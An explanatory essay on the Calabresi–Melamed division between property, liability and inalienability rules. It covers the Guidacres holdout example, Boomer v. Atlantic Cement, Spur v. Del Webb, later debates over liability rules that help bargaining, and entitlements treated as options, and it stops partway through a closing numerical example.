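# Property rules and liability rules: must a taker ask first, or may it take and pay?

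## Three ways to protect what someone holds

A legal system can protect what a person holds with a property rule, a liability rule or an inalienability rule. Under a property rule, a taker needs the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, a taker may act without consent but must pay a price that a court or other official sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell, or may sell only on certain conditions, even if both sides are willing. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, introduced this division to join two subjects that lawyers had usually treated separately, property and torts (the law of accidents, nuisances and other civil wrongs). The article became one of the most influential legal essays of its century. According to Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and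 Douglas Melamed*, the editors of the *Harvard Law Review* nearly rejected it and accepted it only after Calabresi explained it to them in person.

Calabresi and Melamed begin with conflicts in which two people cannot both have their way. For example, Taney likes noise, and his neighbour Marshall likes silence. The state has to favour one of them, and the one it favours has an *entitlement*, a legally backed claim to have his way in that conflict. If the state doesn't choose, the stronger or shrewder neighbour wins. This is true of both private and common property. If Taney grows his own cabbages, Marshall, who is bigger, can take one unless somebody stops him. If Marshall grows communal cabbages and keeps Taney away from them, somebody has to enforce Taney's share. On this view, even a court that leaves the victim of a car accident to bear the loss is not neutral. The state has given the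 driver an entitlement to be free of liability, and it will defend the driver if the victim's friends try to take compensation by force.

The first question is who gets the entitlement. Calabresi and Melamed sort the possible reasons into efficiency, distribution and a remaining category of "other justice reasons", to which they admit they can give little content. They consider an arrangement efficient if no change would benefit the gainers so much that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They call this Pareto optimality, though Kennedy and Fisher identify it with the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which requires only that the gainers could compensate the losers, not that they do.

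Most of the article is about the second question, how to protect the entitlement once somebody has it. Even if Marshall has the right to silence, it is still an open question whether Taney must pay Marshall's price before making any noise, or may make noise at once and pay what a judge thinks the lost silence was worth.

### The three rules, and one house under all of them

A property rule protects an entitlement to the extent that anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder in a voluntary sale. Officials decide who first holds the entitlement but do not set its value. The holder can refuse any offer, for any reason or none. Courts usually enforce the rule with an injunction, an order to stop doing something, and can punish anyone who disobeys it.

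Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement on payment of what Calabresi and Melamed call "an objectively determined value". The official may well try to estimate the holder's reservation price, the lowest sum for which that person would willingly have sold. But a holder who protests that the true figure was higher gets no more. The usual tool here is compensatory damages, money meant to equal the loss and no more. A liability rule therefore gives officials a second job, since they must put a value on the entitlement as well as assign it. (It need not cost the state more overall. Calabresi and Melamed concede that some property rules, such as the right to personal security in a city, are very expensive to enforce.)

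Under an inalienability rule, the state goes further and forbids some or all sales, even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The usual grounds include preventing harm to third parties and protecting sellers from their own choices.

One house can fall under all three rules. If Marshall wants to buy Taney's house, a property rule applies, and he needs Taney's agreement. If the government wants the site, it can use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use on payment of compensation, so Taney has only the protection of a liability rule against the government. While Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent, an inalienability rule applies, and he cannot make a valid sale even if he wants to. Calabresi (2014) later stressed in *A Broader View of the Cathedral* that the framework classifies the situations in which entitlements shift, not the things themselves. For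 example, a person may be forbidden to sell a kidney, yet a driver who destroys it in a crash will probably have to pay for it.

### Four rules for a polluter and a neighbour

Combining the two questions gives four possible outcomes, one of which earlier writers on pollution had overlooked. Suppose Taney now runs a factory whose smoke drifts over Marshall's land. Lawyers had recognised three outcomes. Marshall could get an injunction, Marshall could get damages while the smoke continued, or a court could find no nuisance and give Marshall nothing. Marshall has the entitlement in the first two cases, under a property rule in the first and a liability rule in the second. In the third, Taney has the entitlement under a property rule. In the overlooked fourth outcome, Taney has it under a liability rule.

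| Rule | Who holds the entitlement | Who may force a change | Who pays for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (injunction) | The neighbour | Nobody | The polluter, at a price the neighbour accepts |
| Two (damages) | The neighbour | The polluter, who may pollute without consent | The polluter, at a price a court sets |
| Three (no nuisance) | The polluter | Nobody | The neighbour, at a price the polluter accepts |
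| Four (injunction with compensation) | The polluter | The neighbour, who may stop the pollution | The neighbour, at a price an official sets |

Under Rule Four the victim may stop the harmful activity but must compensate the party who is stopped. Calabresi and Melamed thought that courts would seldom order this, and their reason was practical. A factory usually has many neighbours. If only those who sue must pay, everyone else will wait for somebody else to sue; if all who benefit must pay, a judge has to work out how much each of them gains from cleaner air and then bill people who deny that they gain anything. Legislatures and public agencies are better placed to do it, and often do. (The Arizona Supreme Court nonetheless ordered something of the kind in 1972, apparently without having heard of the article.)

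### Why bargains fail: the park at Guidacres

If bargaining were free, the choice among the four rules would matter much less. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the entitlement. If clean air is worth more to Marshall than smoke is to Taney, Marshall keeps the injunction under rule one and pays Taney to stop under rule three, so the air is clean either way. Calabresi and Melamed accept this, and even call it tautological because the assumption has to include so much. They add that the starting point still affects who is richer, and that richer people will pay more for what they like, so the final amount of smoke or noise may differ.

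In practice, bargaining is not free. *Transaction costs*, in the broad sense used here, are everything that makes a bargain difficult, expensive or impossible, including finding the other side, haggling, bluffing, and not knowing what other people want. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the effects these costs can have with an invented tract of land, Guidacres.

A thousand people own Guidacres in 1,000 equal parcels. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, so the whole tract is worth $8 million to the owners. Each of the 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would pay $100 for a park there, or $10 million in total. The park would therefore create $2 million of value, and many prices would leave every owner and every citizen better off.

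But the sale may never happen. An owner who guesses that the town can afford more than $8,000 a parcel has good reason to hide the lowest price they would accept and ask for more. Such an owner is a *holdout*, someone who refuses a fair price to get a larger share of the buyer's gain. If 800 owners ask for $8,000 and 200 ask for $20,000, the total comes to $10.4 million and the town gives up. The last owner to sell has even more bargaining power, so every owner would like to be last. Once the town has bought 999 parcels at $8,000 each, it would pay up to $2,008,000 for the final one rather than go without the park.

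The buyers can also wreck the bargain. Suppose the owners have all agreed to sell for $8 million. The town's 100,000 citizens each value the park at $100, and the town must raise an average of $80 from each of them. But a citizen who claims not to care for parks can still use this one if the others pay, and one missing contribution hardly changes the chance of raising the money. Calabresi and Melamed call such people *freeloaders*. If more than 20,000 citizens say the park is worth nothing to them, the rest cannot raise $8 million even if each pays the full $100.

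A set price makes the park possible. Officials value each parcel at $8,000 and compel the owners to sell at that price, so no owner can hold out. They also estimate the benefit to the citizens and tax them for it, so no citizen can freeload. A tax of $80 a head exactly covers the payments to the owners. The citizens are then $2 million better off in total, while the owners, who receive only their reservation prices, are no better off than before.

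Even a bargain that succeeds may cost too much. Calabresi and Melamed imagine that a fence or similar device keeps freeloaders out for $1 million, and that spending $500,000 on advertising and cocktail parties persuades the owners to reveal what the land is worth to them. The sale goes through because the park then costs $9.5 million in all, which is less than $10 million. But if officials could have valued the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, the town spent more than it needed to by relying on a market.

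All this depends on the officials' figure, which Calabresi and Melamed warn may be wrong. Suppose Taney owns one of the parcels and says it is worth $12,000 to him, though neighbours have sold identical parcels for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may be attached to the place, and nobody can tell which. Officials therefore pay what the land is worth "objectively", knowing that this may be too much or too little. Besides underpaying an owner, such an error can also lead them to build a park that should not exist. If all 1,000 owners of Guidacres valued their parcels at $12,000, the tract would be worth $12 million to them, more than the park's value of $10 million. Yet officials who looked only at a market price of $8,000 per parcel would record a gain of $2 million and go ahead.

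Calabresi and Melamed do not think this settles the matter in favour of consent. Some defenders of the market argue that it can waste no more than the cost of setting up the bargain, whereas the harm of coercion might be unlimited. Calabresi and Melamed reply that the harm of coercion is sometimes limited too. If the holdouts recently offered their land for $500,000 more than the town's bid, a forced sale at a price between the two cannot cost them more than $500,000. And although people may resent being forced to sell by the state, those who lose their park to a few holdouts may be resentful too.

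### When to use which rule, and who ends up richer

Most readers took from the article the rule of thumb that the law should require consent where bargaining is easy and let an official set the price where it is not. With a single polluter and a single neighbour, a property rule works even if the court gives the entitlement to the wrong one, because a sale can correct the mistake. With 10,000 neighbours, a property rule does not work, because whatever the court decides will probably stand. Taney could hardly buy out all the neighbours if they had an injunction, and they could hardly raise the money to buy out Taney if they had none.

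Accidents are an extreme case. Under a property rule, drivers would have to find everyone they might injure and buy the right to injure them in advance, so almost nobody could drive. Society instead applies a liability rule, which lets people drive but makes them pay for the injuries they cause, although victims can plausibly say they would not have agreed to the injury for such a sum.

Calabresi and Melamed qualify the rule of thumb that high transaction costs call for a liability rule. If the court already knows who can avoid the harm most cheaply, it can put the cost on that party directly, and no bargain or official price is needed to correct the result. A liability rule is worth its expense only where bargaining is hard and the court is unsure which use is worth more. Damages then serve as a test. If the factory can pay for the harm and still make a profit, the smoke was worth its cost,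 provided the damages are about right. Where one side could buy out the other but not the reverse, the court can also give the entitlement to the side that would find it harder to buy, so that a sale can still correct a mistake. Kennedy and Fisher complain that a large group of later scholars, led by Richard Posner, cited the article for the simple version and neglected the qualifications.

Calabresi also complained that many economic analyses of law, "perhaps my own included," had treated the official price as an imitation of a market price. Sometimes it is, but a polity may also set it higher or lower because it wants certain entitlements to change hands less or more often than they would in a market. On this later view, a liability rule is a tool in its own right, and it makes sense to use one even where a market is available.

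Calabresi and Melamed considered distribution from the start. They imagine a factory that burns cheap coal, sending smoke over a very wealthy part of town. Its workers have low incomes, most of its customers are poor, and the society wants more equality. An injunction under rule one might be efficient if the smoke costs the homeowners more than the coal saves, but the workers and customers would bear the loss. Damages under rule two would test whether the smoke is worth its cost, but might still close the factory. Rule three protects the workers' incomes, but leaves the smoke in place even if better coal would cost less than the harm, because the homeowners cannot organise to pay for it. Only rule four gives the homeowners clean air and the factory the money for better coal. Calabresi and Melamed designed the example to produce this result, and say openly that one could construct an equally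 good example for any of the rules. It does show that two equally efficient rules can leave quite different people poorer.

Officials who set a price can also adjust it to favour one side. Calabresi and Melamed observe that awards in accident cases and under eminent domain have clearly varied with society's distributive aims. This makes them uneasy, because a lawsuit between two parties is an awkward place to decide how wealth should be distributed.

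### Boomer v. Atlantic Cement

Scholars who argue about damages and injunctions nearly always discuss *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, which New York's highest court decided in March 1970 and which Calabresi and Melamed cite as an instance of rule two. In September 1962 the Atlantic Cement Company began production at a plant near Albany that had cost it more than $40 million. Dust fell on the neighbours' land and blasting shook it. The trial judge, Herzberg (1967), found that the company had installed the most efficient dust controls available but had still created a nuisance. The market value of the Boomers' property had fallen from $25,000 to $12,500, and that of the Kinley family's from $140,000 to $70,000. The permanent loss to all the plaintiffs came to $185,000. Herzberg refused an injunction because of the hardship it would cause the public, and awarded damages only up to the time of the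 trial, which left the neighbours free to sue again as further harm occurred. Herzberg also offered the figures for permanent loss as a basis for settlement, but the parties did not reach one.

On appeal, the court faced a settled New York rule that neighbours who proved a nuisance and substantial damage got an injunction, however lopsided the costs. The court had earlier upheld an injunction against a pulp mill that cost more than a million dollars and polluted a stream beside a farm, and damage of $100 a year had counted as substantial. Applied literally, the rule would have immediately closed the cement plant, which had over $45 million invested in it and employed more than 300 people. None of the judges wanted that. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*, Bergan (1970) wrote for the majority, which granted the injunction but ordered that it lapse once the company paid permanent damages. The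 money would pay for a "servitude on land", a burden that binds later owners, so neither the plaintiffs nor anyone who bought their land could sue over the same dust.

The majority had considered a different order, under which the plant would close in 18 months unless it fixed its dust problem. Bergan rejected this option for two reasons. Better dust control depended on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not speed up. The company would also come under pressure to pay whatever the neighbours asked as the deadline approached, which is a holdout problem in Calabresi and Melamed's terms. Judge Jasen, who dissented, would have imposed the deadline. He said that awarding damages instead was "licensing a continuing wrong" and would remove the company's incentive to reduce the dust. He also argued that the state constitution allows private property to be taken only for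 public use, and that a cement company's profit is not a public use.

*Boomer* is a famous but imperfect illustration of the rule of thumb. The company could easily have found and met the neighbours, since there were only a handful. Bargaining was risky because the two sides had such unequal stakes. The plant had cost over 240 times the neighbours' estimated loss, and a company facing closure might have paid many times that loss to stay open.

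The appeal court sent the cases back for the trial court to reassess the damages, which the first judge had put at $185,000 in total. By April 1971 all but three cases had settled. The Kinleys went to trial again, and this time the judge put the permanent damage to their land at $140,000, twice the 1967 figure, and added $35,000 for the years before the first trial. Kane (1973), in *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co*, upheld the award. Part of the increase came from the later date of valuation, since the land without the nuisance was now worth $265,000, up from $140,000. Still, one family received nearly as much as the first judge had thought was due to everybody. The trial court also rejected two valuation methods that went beyond the market price, calling them punitive and inflated. The Kinleys therefore got nothing for any extra value their home had to them, the loss that Calabresi and Melamed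 had warned of in their Guidacres example.

### Why not simply charge the thief?

Near the end of their article, Calabresi and Melamed take up a question that beginning law students ask. If a polluter may do harm and pay for it, why not only charge a robber the value of the goods? If the robber values the goods more than their owner does, the transfer would even seem efficient.

One reason to make thieves pay more than the value of what they steal is that they often escape, so a thief who paid only for the thefts that were discovered would still profit from the rest. Calabresi and Melamed accept this reason but think it insufficient, because most people would want a penalty above the value of the goods even if the police caught every thief. They think a better reason is that charging thieves only an official valuation would turn every property rule into a liability rule. Officials can only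 approximate what a thing is worth to its owner, and a thief's willingness to pay that amount is no evidence that the thief values the thing more than the owner does. Suppose a court would price a bicycle at $100, its owner would not sell it for less than $150, and a thief would pay up to $120. If the thief takes the bicycle and pays $100, the transfer looks like an improvement because the thief values the bicycle above the court's price, but it loses $30 of value because the owner valued the bicycle at $150 and the thief values it at only $120.

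The same could happen to a driver's victim or a polluter's neighbour, and the law allows it in those cases, but the thief could have asked first. A driver does not know whom the car will hit, and a polluter may face thousands of neighbours, whereas a thief knows what to take and from whom, and could have made the owner an offer at little expense. Where a polluter could do the same, Calabresi and Melamed see no efficiency reason to let the polluter take and pay either.

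A thief therefore does harm beyond the victim's loss. Even if a court were certain that the stolen goods were worth no more than a given sum, and the thief were ready to pay it, Calabresi and Melamed would not accept that sum as the whole penalty. They would add an "undefinable kicker", an extra amount that cannot be derived from the victim's loss, because its purpose is to keep people from changing property rules into liability rules whenever they please.

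## The case for liability rules, even where people can bargain

Under the usual rule of thumb, an official sets a price only where bargaining is hard. In the mid-1990s, four legal scholars argued that two further objections to liability rules are weaker than they seem. The first is that a court rarely knows what a holder has lost, but Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell claimed that a court can do well using only the average loss. The second is that neighbours who can talk to each other don't seem to need a court to set a price, but Ian Ayres and Eric Talley claimed that a set price can help people reach a bargain.

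### What a court can do with an average

A taker usually knows what an activity is worth to them, and charging a price lets them act on that knowledge. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, conclude that for some important harms, such as pollution, a liability rule does better than a property rule even if the court knows little about the harm. The court can charge the average loss for harms of that kind, without finding out what the particular holder lost, and leave takers to decide whether their own gain is larger.

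Suppose the parties cannot bargain. The taker's gain and the holder's harm are each equally likely to be any sum from $0 to $100, and the two are independent. If the court always forbids the activity, the net gain is zero. If the court always allows it, the expected net gain is also zero, because the gain and the harm both average $50. If the court instead allows the activity but charges the taker $50, takers who would gain less than $50 stay away. The other half go ahead and gain $75 on average, while the harm still averages $50. That leaves an average surplus of $25 in half of all cases, or an expected net gain of $12.50.

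A court that knew each holder's exact harm could charge that amount. The activity would then go ahead only when the gain exceeded the harm, and the expected net gain would be about $16.70. Charging the average harm achieves three-quarters of that gain, but it produces the wrong result in one case out of four. A taker who would gain $60 will pay the $50 charge even if the harm is $90, and a taker who would gain $40 will stay away even if the harm is only $10. Always forbidding or always allowing the activity would produce the wrong result in half of all cases.

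The charge does not have to equal the average harm exactly. If the court charges D dollars, a share (100 − D)/100 of takers go ahead, and their average gain is (100 + D)/2. Subtracting the average harm of $50 and multiplying by the share who go ahead gives an expected net gain of D(100 − D)/200 per case. Even a $30 charge would yield $10.50 per case. In this example, any charge between $0 and $100 beats both flat rules.

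Kaplow and Shavell reach the same conclusion for pollution taxes, which also put a price on harm. They do not extend it to possessions, and they explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules.

### Bargaining when both sides hide their values

Richard Posner had argued that when bargaining is easy, the law should make the holder's right absolute or nearly so, because anyone who values the thing more will then have to negotiate for it. In *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995), Ayres and Talley answered that such negotiations can still fail, because each side knows only what the thing is worth to itself. Under a property rule the holder can only sell and the taker can only buy, so the holder has a reason to exaggerate the thing's value and the taker has a reason to understate it. As a result, they may miss a deal that would have suited both.

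People bluff less when they don't know which side of the deal they will be on. Ayres and Talley imagine that Smith and Jones each own a partial claim to a piece of land, and that neither can build a shopping mall there without buying the other out. If Smith makes a very low offer for Jones's claim, Jones can propose to buy Smith's claim on similar terms. Smith therefore has a reason to name a figure closer to the truth. The article's title refers to King Solomon, who found out which of two women was a baby's mother by threatening to cut the baby in half. (Ayres and Talley point out that this would not have worked if both women had known how he would decide.)

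A liability rule also divides an entitlement, because the taker has a right to take at the set price. Suppose that price is $50. Two quite different bargains are now possible:

- The holder may pay the taker not to take. If the thing is worth $90 to the holder and $60 to the taker, then without a deal the taker takes it, pays $50 and comes out $10 ahead, and the holder is left with $50. If the holder instead pays the taker $15 to leave it alone, the holder ends up with $75 and the taker with $15.
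- The taker may buy for less than the set price. If the thing is worth $10 to the holder and $30 to the taker, the taker won't pay $50 for it, so without a deal it stays where it is worth less. A sale at $25 leaves the holder $15 better off and the taker $5 better off.

When a liability rule lets someone take a thing for $50, a holder who offers to pay them not to take it must value it at more than $50, and a holder who offers to sell it must value it at less. A holder who values it at $40 won't pay to prevent a taking that would bring in $50. One who values it at $65 won't sell for less than $50, and can't sell for more because a buyer could take it for $50 instead. Holders can still bluff about how far above or below $50 their value is, but they have less room to do so. Under a property rule every holder can only offer to sell, so the offer doesn't reveal which side of $50 their value is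 on.

This doesn't yet prove that the parties end up better off, because a set price also gives takers new reasons to bluff. Ayres and Talley therefore worked out a full example. The holder's value is again anywhere from $0 to $100, but the taker's is either $40 or $60, with equal probability. The holder announces which kind of deal they want, the taker makes one final offer, and the holder accepts or refuses. If there is no deal, the taker decides whether to take and pay. If the thing always went to whoever valued it more, its average value to that person would be $63.

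Under a property rule, a taker who values the thing at $40 offers $20, the offer that maximizes expected profit. A higher offer would be more likely to succeed but would leave less profit if it did. By the same reasoning, a taker who values the thing at $60 offers $30. Holders who value it at less than $20 sell to either taker, and those who value it at between $20 and $30 sell only to the $60 taker. A quarter of all pairs make a deal, and the thing is worth an average of $59.75 to whoever ends up with it.

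With damages of $50, takers who would otherwise take and pay make the same offers as takers who would not. A taker who values the thing at $60 pretends to value it less in the hope of buying it for $32.50. Holders know this, so they are less willing to sell. A holder who values the thing at $15 and refuses $32.50 has an even chance of receiving $50 or keeping the thing, which averages $32.50, so only holders with values below $15 accept. Takers also offer not to take in return for $17.50, and only holders with values above $85 pay. Now 30% of pairs make a deal, and the average value is $59.88.

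The two sides' combined expected value is therefore about 12 cents higher under the liability rule. Ayres and Talley say that the difference can reach $3 if the taker's value is $20 or $80 instead of $40 or $60. Only takers gain, however. They expect $8.75 under the liability rule instead of $6.50 under the property rule, while holders expect about $51.13 instead of $53.25.

The result also depends on two conditions. First, the holder must be able to announce which kind of deal they want before bargaining. Otherwise the two sides make no deals under the liability rule, and the average value drops to $55, well below the property rule's average. Second, the damages must be a fixed sum that both sides know in advance. If a court tries to match the award to each holder's actual loss, only the holder knows how large that loss would be, so the holder can bluff about that too. Accurate damages can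 therefore make matters worse when people can bargain, even though they are ideal when nobody can.

### A head start or a better bargain?

Kaplow and Shavell agreed that liability rules could do better in such cases, but not that they did so by helping people to bargain. In *Do liability rules facilitate bargaining?* (1995), they argued that Ayres and Talley's own example supports the opposite conclusion. To see what bargaining contributes, we need to know how well each rule would do without it.

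| Rule | Average value without bargaining | Average value with bargaining | Added by bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rule | $50.00 | $59.75 | $9.75 |
| Liability rule, damages of $50 | $55.00 | $59.88 | $4.88 |

Bargaining adds twice as much under the property rule, although fewer pairs make a deal, because half of the deals under the liability rule don't change who gets the thing. A taker with a value of $60 who buys for $32.50 would have taken it anyway, and a taker with a value of $40 who accepts $17.50 to leave it alone wouldn't have taken it anyway. Only 15% of pairs make a deal that changes the outcome under the liability rule, compared with 25% under the property rule. The liability rule still comes out ahead because it had a $5 lead before any bargaining.

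Kaplow and Shavell suspected that this pattern is general. The liability rule does better when nobody can bargain, and the two rules do equally well when everybody bargains perfectly, so perfect bargaining must add more under the property rule. For example, if the results without bargaining are $90 for the liability rule and $70 for the property rule, and perfect bargaining would bring both to $100, then when half of the worthwhile deals succeed, the liability rule reaches $95 and the property rule $85. Kaplow and Shavell call this account of imperfect bargaining "only a guess".

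Ayres and Talley, in *Distinguishing between consensual and nonconsensual advantages of liability rules*, conceded that their example had not separated the head start from any improvement in bargaining. They offered a new example to do so, and called their thesis a "possibility theorem", meaning only that a liability rule might make trade easier. Their original article had also given a reason to doubt that the head start is the whole explanation. Damages that match each holder's loss have an even bigger head start than a fixed sum, yet in Ayres and Talley's analysis they can do worse once the parties can bargain.

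The two pairs disagree about the cause but accept the same conclusion. Posner's claim that property rules are always more efficient when bargaining costs little is false if people hide their values, because a set price can produce a better result even between two people who are free to negotiate. If Kaplow and Shavell are right, this advantage matters most where many deals fail and disappears as bargaining approaches perfection. These arguments don't settle whether a set price commonly improves the bargaining itself, since an example can show only that it sometimes does.

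*Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* (Hylton 2005) treats cases where the parties can easily meet but often fail to agree as a separate category. Hylton argues that the choice of rule in these cases depends on whether the loss from failed bargains exceeds the subjective value that damages leave out. Hylton observes that nuisance law often uses damages between neighbours who could easily meet, whereas labour law has kept a modified property rule even though employers and workers may well fail to agree.

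### What the numbers take for granted

All these figures leave out the cost of lawsuits, people's dislike of risk and anything that holders might do to affect the harm, which Kaplow and Shavell set aside. Adding such factors to the example of gains and harms from $0 to $100 shows how much they matter.

The taker must be able to pay. Someone who has only $20 will treat damages of $50 as a charge of $20, and the expected net gain falls from $12.50 to $8. Someone who has nothing will go ahead whenever there is anything to gain, so the expected net gain is zero, as it is when the court always allows the activity. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives this as a reason to regulate dangerous activities directly instead of relying on damages. Another reason is that the injurer may not be sued. If holders sue only half the time, a charge of $50 has an expected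 cost of $25, and the net gain falls to about $9.40.

A liability rule also needs cheap courts to keep its advantage. Half of all takers go ahead when the charge is $50, so if each case costs the public $25 to decide, court costs average $12.50 per potential taker, which cancels the rule's $12.50 advantage over a costless ban.

It also matters that the taker's gain and the holder's harm are independent. Often they aren't, because what makes a beach or a quiet valley valuable to a developer also makes it valuable to the people who live there. In an extreme case, the harm is always $10 more than the gain, with gains from $0 to $90 and harms from $10 to $100. If the court charges the average harm of $55, every taker who gains more than $55 goes ahead and does $10 more harm than good, so the court should have forbidden the activity. This is also a problem for Ayres and Talley's argument. If the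 taker is unsure of the thing's value and treats the holder's opinion as evidence, a holder who offers money to prevent a taking tells the taker that the thing is worth having.

Holders may also waste money defending themselves. Hylton reports Posner's objection that if damages equal the average harm, people who expect to lose more than the average will take precautions. A holder who would lose $90 faces an even chance of a taking that pays only $50, so would spend up to $20 to prevent it. But the takers who would go ahead gain $75 on average, so preventing the taking saves society only $7.50 on average.

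### Whether judges can value the loss

The remaining assumption is that a court's errors cancel out over many cases, so that damages are right on average. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, doubt that judges can value losses well enough to justify the usual preference for damages when bargaining is hard. They credit the objection to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. As at Guidacres, damages set too low can let a wasteful taking go ahead, and damages set too high can stop pollution that does more good than harm.

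Krier and Schwab's own argument is that the two difficulties tend to occur together. Thousands of neighbours can't easily bargain with a factory, and a judge can't easily find out how much its smoke harms each of them. If there is only one neighbour, the bargain may fail because the neighbour is hiding what clean air is worth to them. Krier and Schwab remark that people who can hide their values from each other "can hide them from a judge". When these values are known, a judge can value the loss, but the parties can probably reach a deal without one.

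They also mock the advice in later editions of Posner's textbook, which favours damages if transaction costs are high but adds in a footnote that there is a case for an injunction if the court can't compute damages accurately. Both conditions often hold at once, so a judge who followed the advice would go back and forth between the two remedies for ever.

Kaplow and Shavell would have courts set damages at the average harm. In one of their examples, the harm is equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500, and the court awards $1,000. Krier and Schwab ask how the judge learned those three figures, let alone that they are equally likely. Kaplow and Shavell also suggest that experts could draw up tables of the losses that market prices leave out, which courts could consult at almost no cost in each case. The tables would make estimates cheaper to apply, but the experts would still have to estimate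 the losses.

The objection is stronger against attempts to value one person's loss than against the use of an average. One holder's private information doesn't alter the average harm, and a court or agency that sees many similar cases can improve its estimate over time. Consistent bias is a more serious problem. Courts usually measure the loss by market price, which Krier and Schwab expect to be too low more often than too high, because people who value their property at less than the market price tend to sell it. Suppose that takers still gain anything from $0 to $100, but that the harm now lies between $60 and $100 and averages $80. Damages of $80 give an expected net gain of $2 per case. If the court sets damages at $40, six takers in ten go ahead and gain $70 on average. The expected net loss is then $6 per case, so an injunction would have been better.

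## Entitlements as options to buy or sell at a set price

When a court limits a holder to damages, the taker gets what is known in finance as a *call option*, the right to force a sale at a set price. The damages are the price, and the taker is free not to buy. In *Optimal Delegation and Decoupling in the Design of Liability Rules*, Ayres and Goldbart trace this view of liability rules to a 1993 article by Madeline Morris. They add that property rules can also be seen as options, with a price so high that no taker would pay it.

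Traders also use *put options*, which give the holder the right to make someone else buy at a set price. Several scholars, including Morris, Ayres, and Krier and Schwab, therefore asked whether the holder of an entitlement might have the same right. In a pollution dispute, this adds two rules to the original four. Ayres and Goldbart number them Five and Six, though some writers swap the numbers.

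| Rule | Who starts with the entitlement | Who chooses | The choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (call) | The neighbour | The polluter | Pollute and pay, or stop and pay nothing |
| Four (call) | The polluter | The neighbour | Pay to stop the pollution, or put up with it |
| Five (put) | The polluter | The polluter | Stop and be paid, or pollute and receive nothing |
| Six (put) | The neighbour | The neighbour | Accept the pollution and be paid, or stop it and receive nothing |

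Ayres and Goldbart knew of no court that had used a put to settle a nuisance dispute, but puts are common elsewhere in the law. The owner of a stolen watch may sue for the watch or for its value, and suing for the value in effect makes the thief buy it. If a tenant stays on after the lease ends, the landlord may evict the tenant or, in some places, insist on up to another year's rent. A landowner whose neighbour builds a wall across the boundary may have the wall removed or make the neighbour buy the strip of land.

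### The feedlot beside Sun City

The best-known example of Rule Four is *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.*, which the Arizona Supreme Court decided in 1972. The feedlot in the case, where cattle were fattened for slaughter, opened in 1956 in farming country west of Phoenix. Collins reports in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant* that about 25 feedlots and dairies were within seven miles by 1959. That year the developer Del Webb bought 20,000 acres nearby to build Sun City, a retirement town. The land cost $750 an acre, against about $2,000 on the edge of Phoenix, a difference of $25 million on the whole site.

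Spur bought the feedlot in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 acres to 114, raising its capacity from about 13,000 cattle to as many as 30,000. Although the feedlot was there first, much of the herd arrived after the first residents. Webb meanwhile built towards the feedlot, and by 1967 its houses were only 500 feet from the cattle. Webb sued, complaining that the smell and flies made its southern lots impossible to sell. The trial judge found a public nuisance, ordered Spur to leave and refused to make Webb pay for the move.

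Spur appealed against the permanent injunction, Webb cross-appealed, and Justice Cameron wrote the opinion for a unanimous court. If Webb had been the only victim, the judges would have felt justified in refusing relief, because Webb had "come to the nuisance", meaning that it had moved in beside an existing one. But they wanted to protect the residents, so Spur had to leave. Webb, which had brought the residents there and profited from cheap rural land, had to pay Spur "a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down". The judges said that Spur would have borne its own costs if it had settled on the outskirts of a city that then grew towards it.

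The justices left the trial court to work out the sum. Collins points out that the opinion is unclear about whether Webb owed Spur all its losses or only a reasonable part of them. About 145 residents had brought their own suit against Spur for damages, and in February 1973 the Supreme Court let Spur bring Webb into that case as a party that might have to reimburse it. The local News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973) objected that the victims should decide whom to sue.

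*Spur* doesn't quite fit Rule Four in the table. Under that rule, Webb would have known the price before deciding whether getting rid of the smell was worth it. Instead, the court ordered the feedlot to move and Webb to pay before anyone had set a price. According to the News-Sun, the feedlot had already moved in 1971. Ayres and Goldbart speculate that the court might have let Webb withdraw its complaint and keep its money. At the least, later developers in Arizona would know that by asking for an injunction they might be agreeing to pay for it.

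Krier and Schwab think Webb would have chosen badly anyway. It cared mainly about its unsold lots and had much less reason to care about people who had already bought. As a result, nobody with the right incentives compared the harm to the town with the cost of the move, which Spur's lawyer put at nearly $2 million. Nor did anyone have to compare the move with a cheaper remedy. In 1970, as the News-Sun reported, Spur had spent about $4,000 on perforated pipes that released a chemical to neutralise the smell. Spur said the pipes worked, though it had an interest in saying so.

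Courts have seldom repeated the order, partly because few cases have anyone like Webb, a single company that brought the neighbours to the nuisance and can be made to pay. Without such a company the neighbours must pay, and the freeloader problem returns. Krier and Schwab don't think a class action, in which one lawyer represents the whole group, would solve this, because the lawyer can't know what clean air is worth to each client and may care more about the fee than the clients' interests.

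It is also unclear who would bring the case. Victims won't sue for an order that requires them to pay, and polluters who sue to be paid for stopping may have to pay damages instead. Legislatures can act without a lawsuit, for example by paying farmers to leave land unplanted.

### Who should choose

Krier and Schwab's own solution is a put for the polluter, which they call the "double reverse twist". Suppose a judge estimates that a feedlot does $100,000 of harm to its neighbours. The feedlot may stay and receive nothing, or close and collect $100,000 from them. If the business is worth $50,000 it will close, and if it is worth $500,000 it will stay, and both results are efficient. The neighbours have to pay if it closes, but they don't have to agree on anything. The general principle is that the choice should go to whoever can make it most easily, usually the side with fewer people.

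Ayres and Goldbart conclude that in disputes between two parties, the choice should usually go to the party whose valuation of the entitlement the court knows least about. If the court already knows what the entitlement is worth to one party, it can predict what that party will choose and learns nothing by offering the choice.

Suppose a polluter's gain is equally likely to be anything from $40 to $60, and the neighbour's harm anything from $0 to $100. Each knows only their own figure, the two figures are independent, and the parties can't bargain. Both figures average $50, so the court sets the price at $50. A flat ban and a flat permission would each give an expected net gain of zero.

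- If the polluter has the option, it pollutes when its gain is above $50. That happens half the time, with an average gain of $55 and an average harm of $50, so the expected net gain is $2.50.
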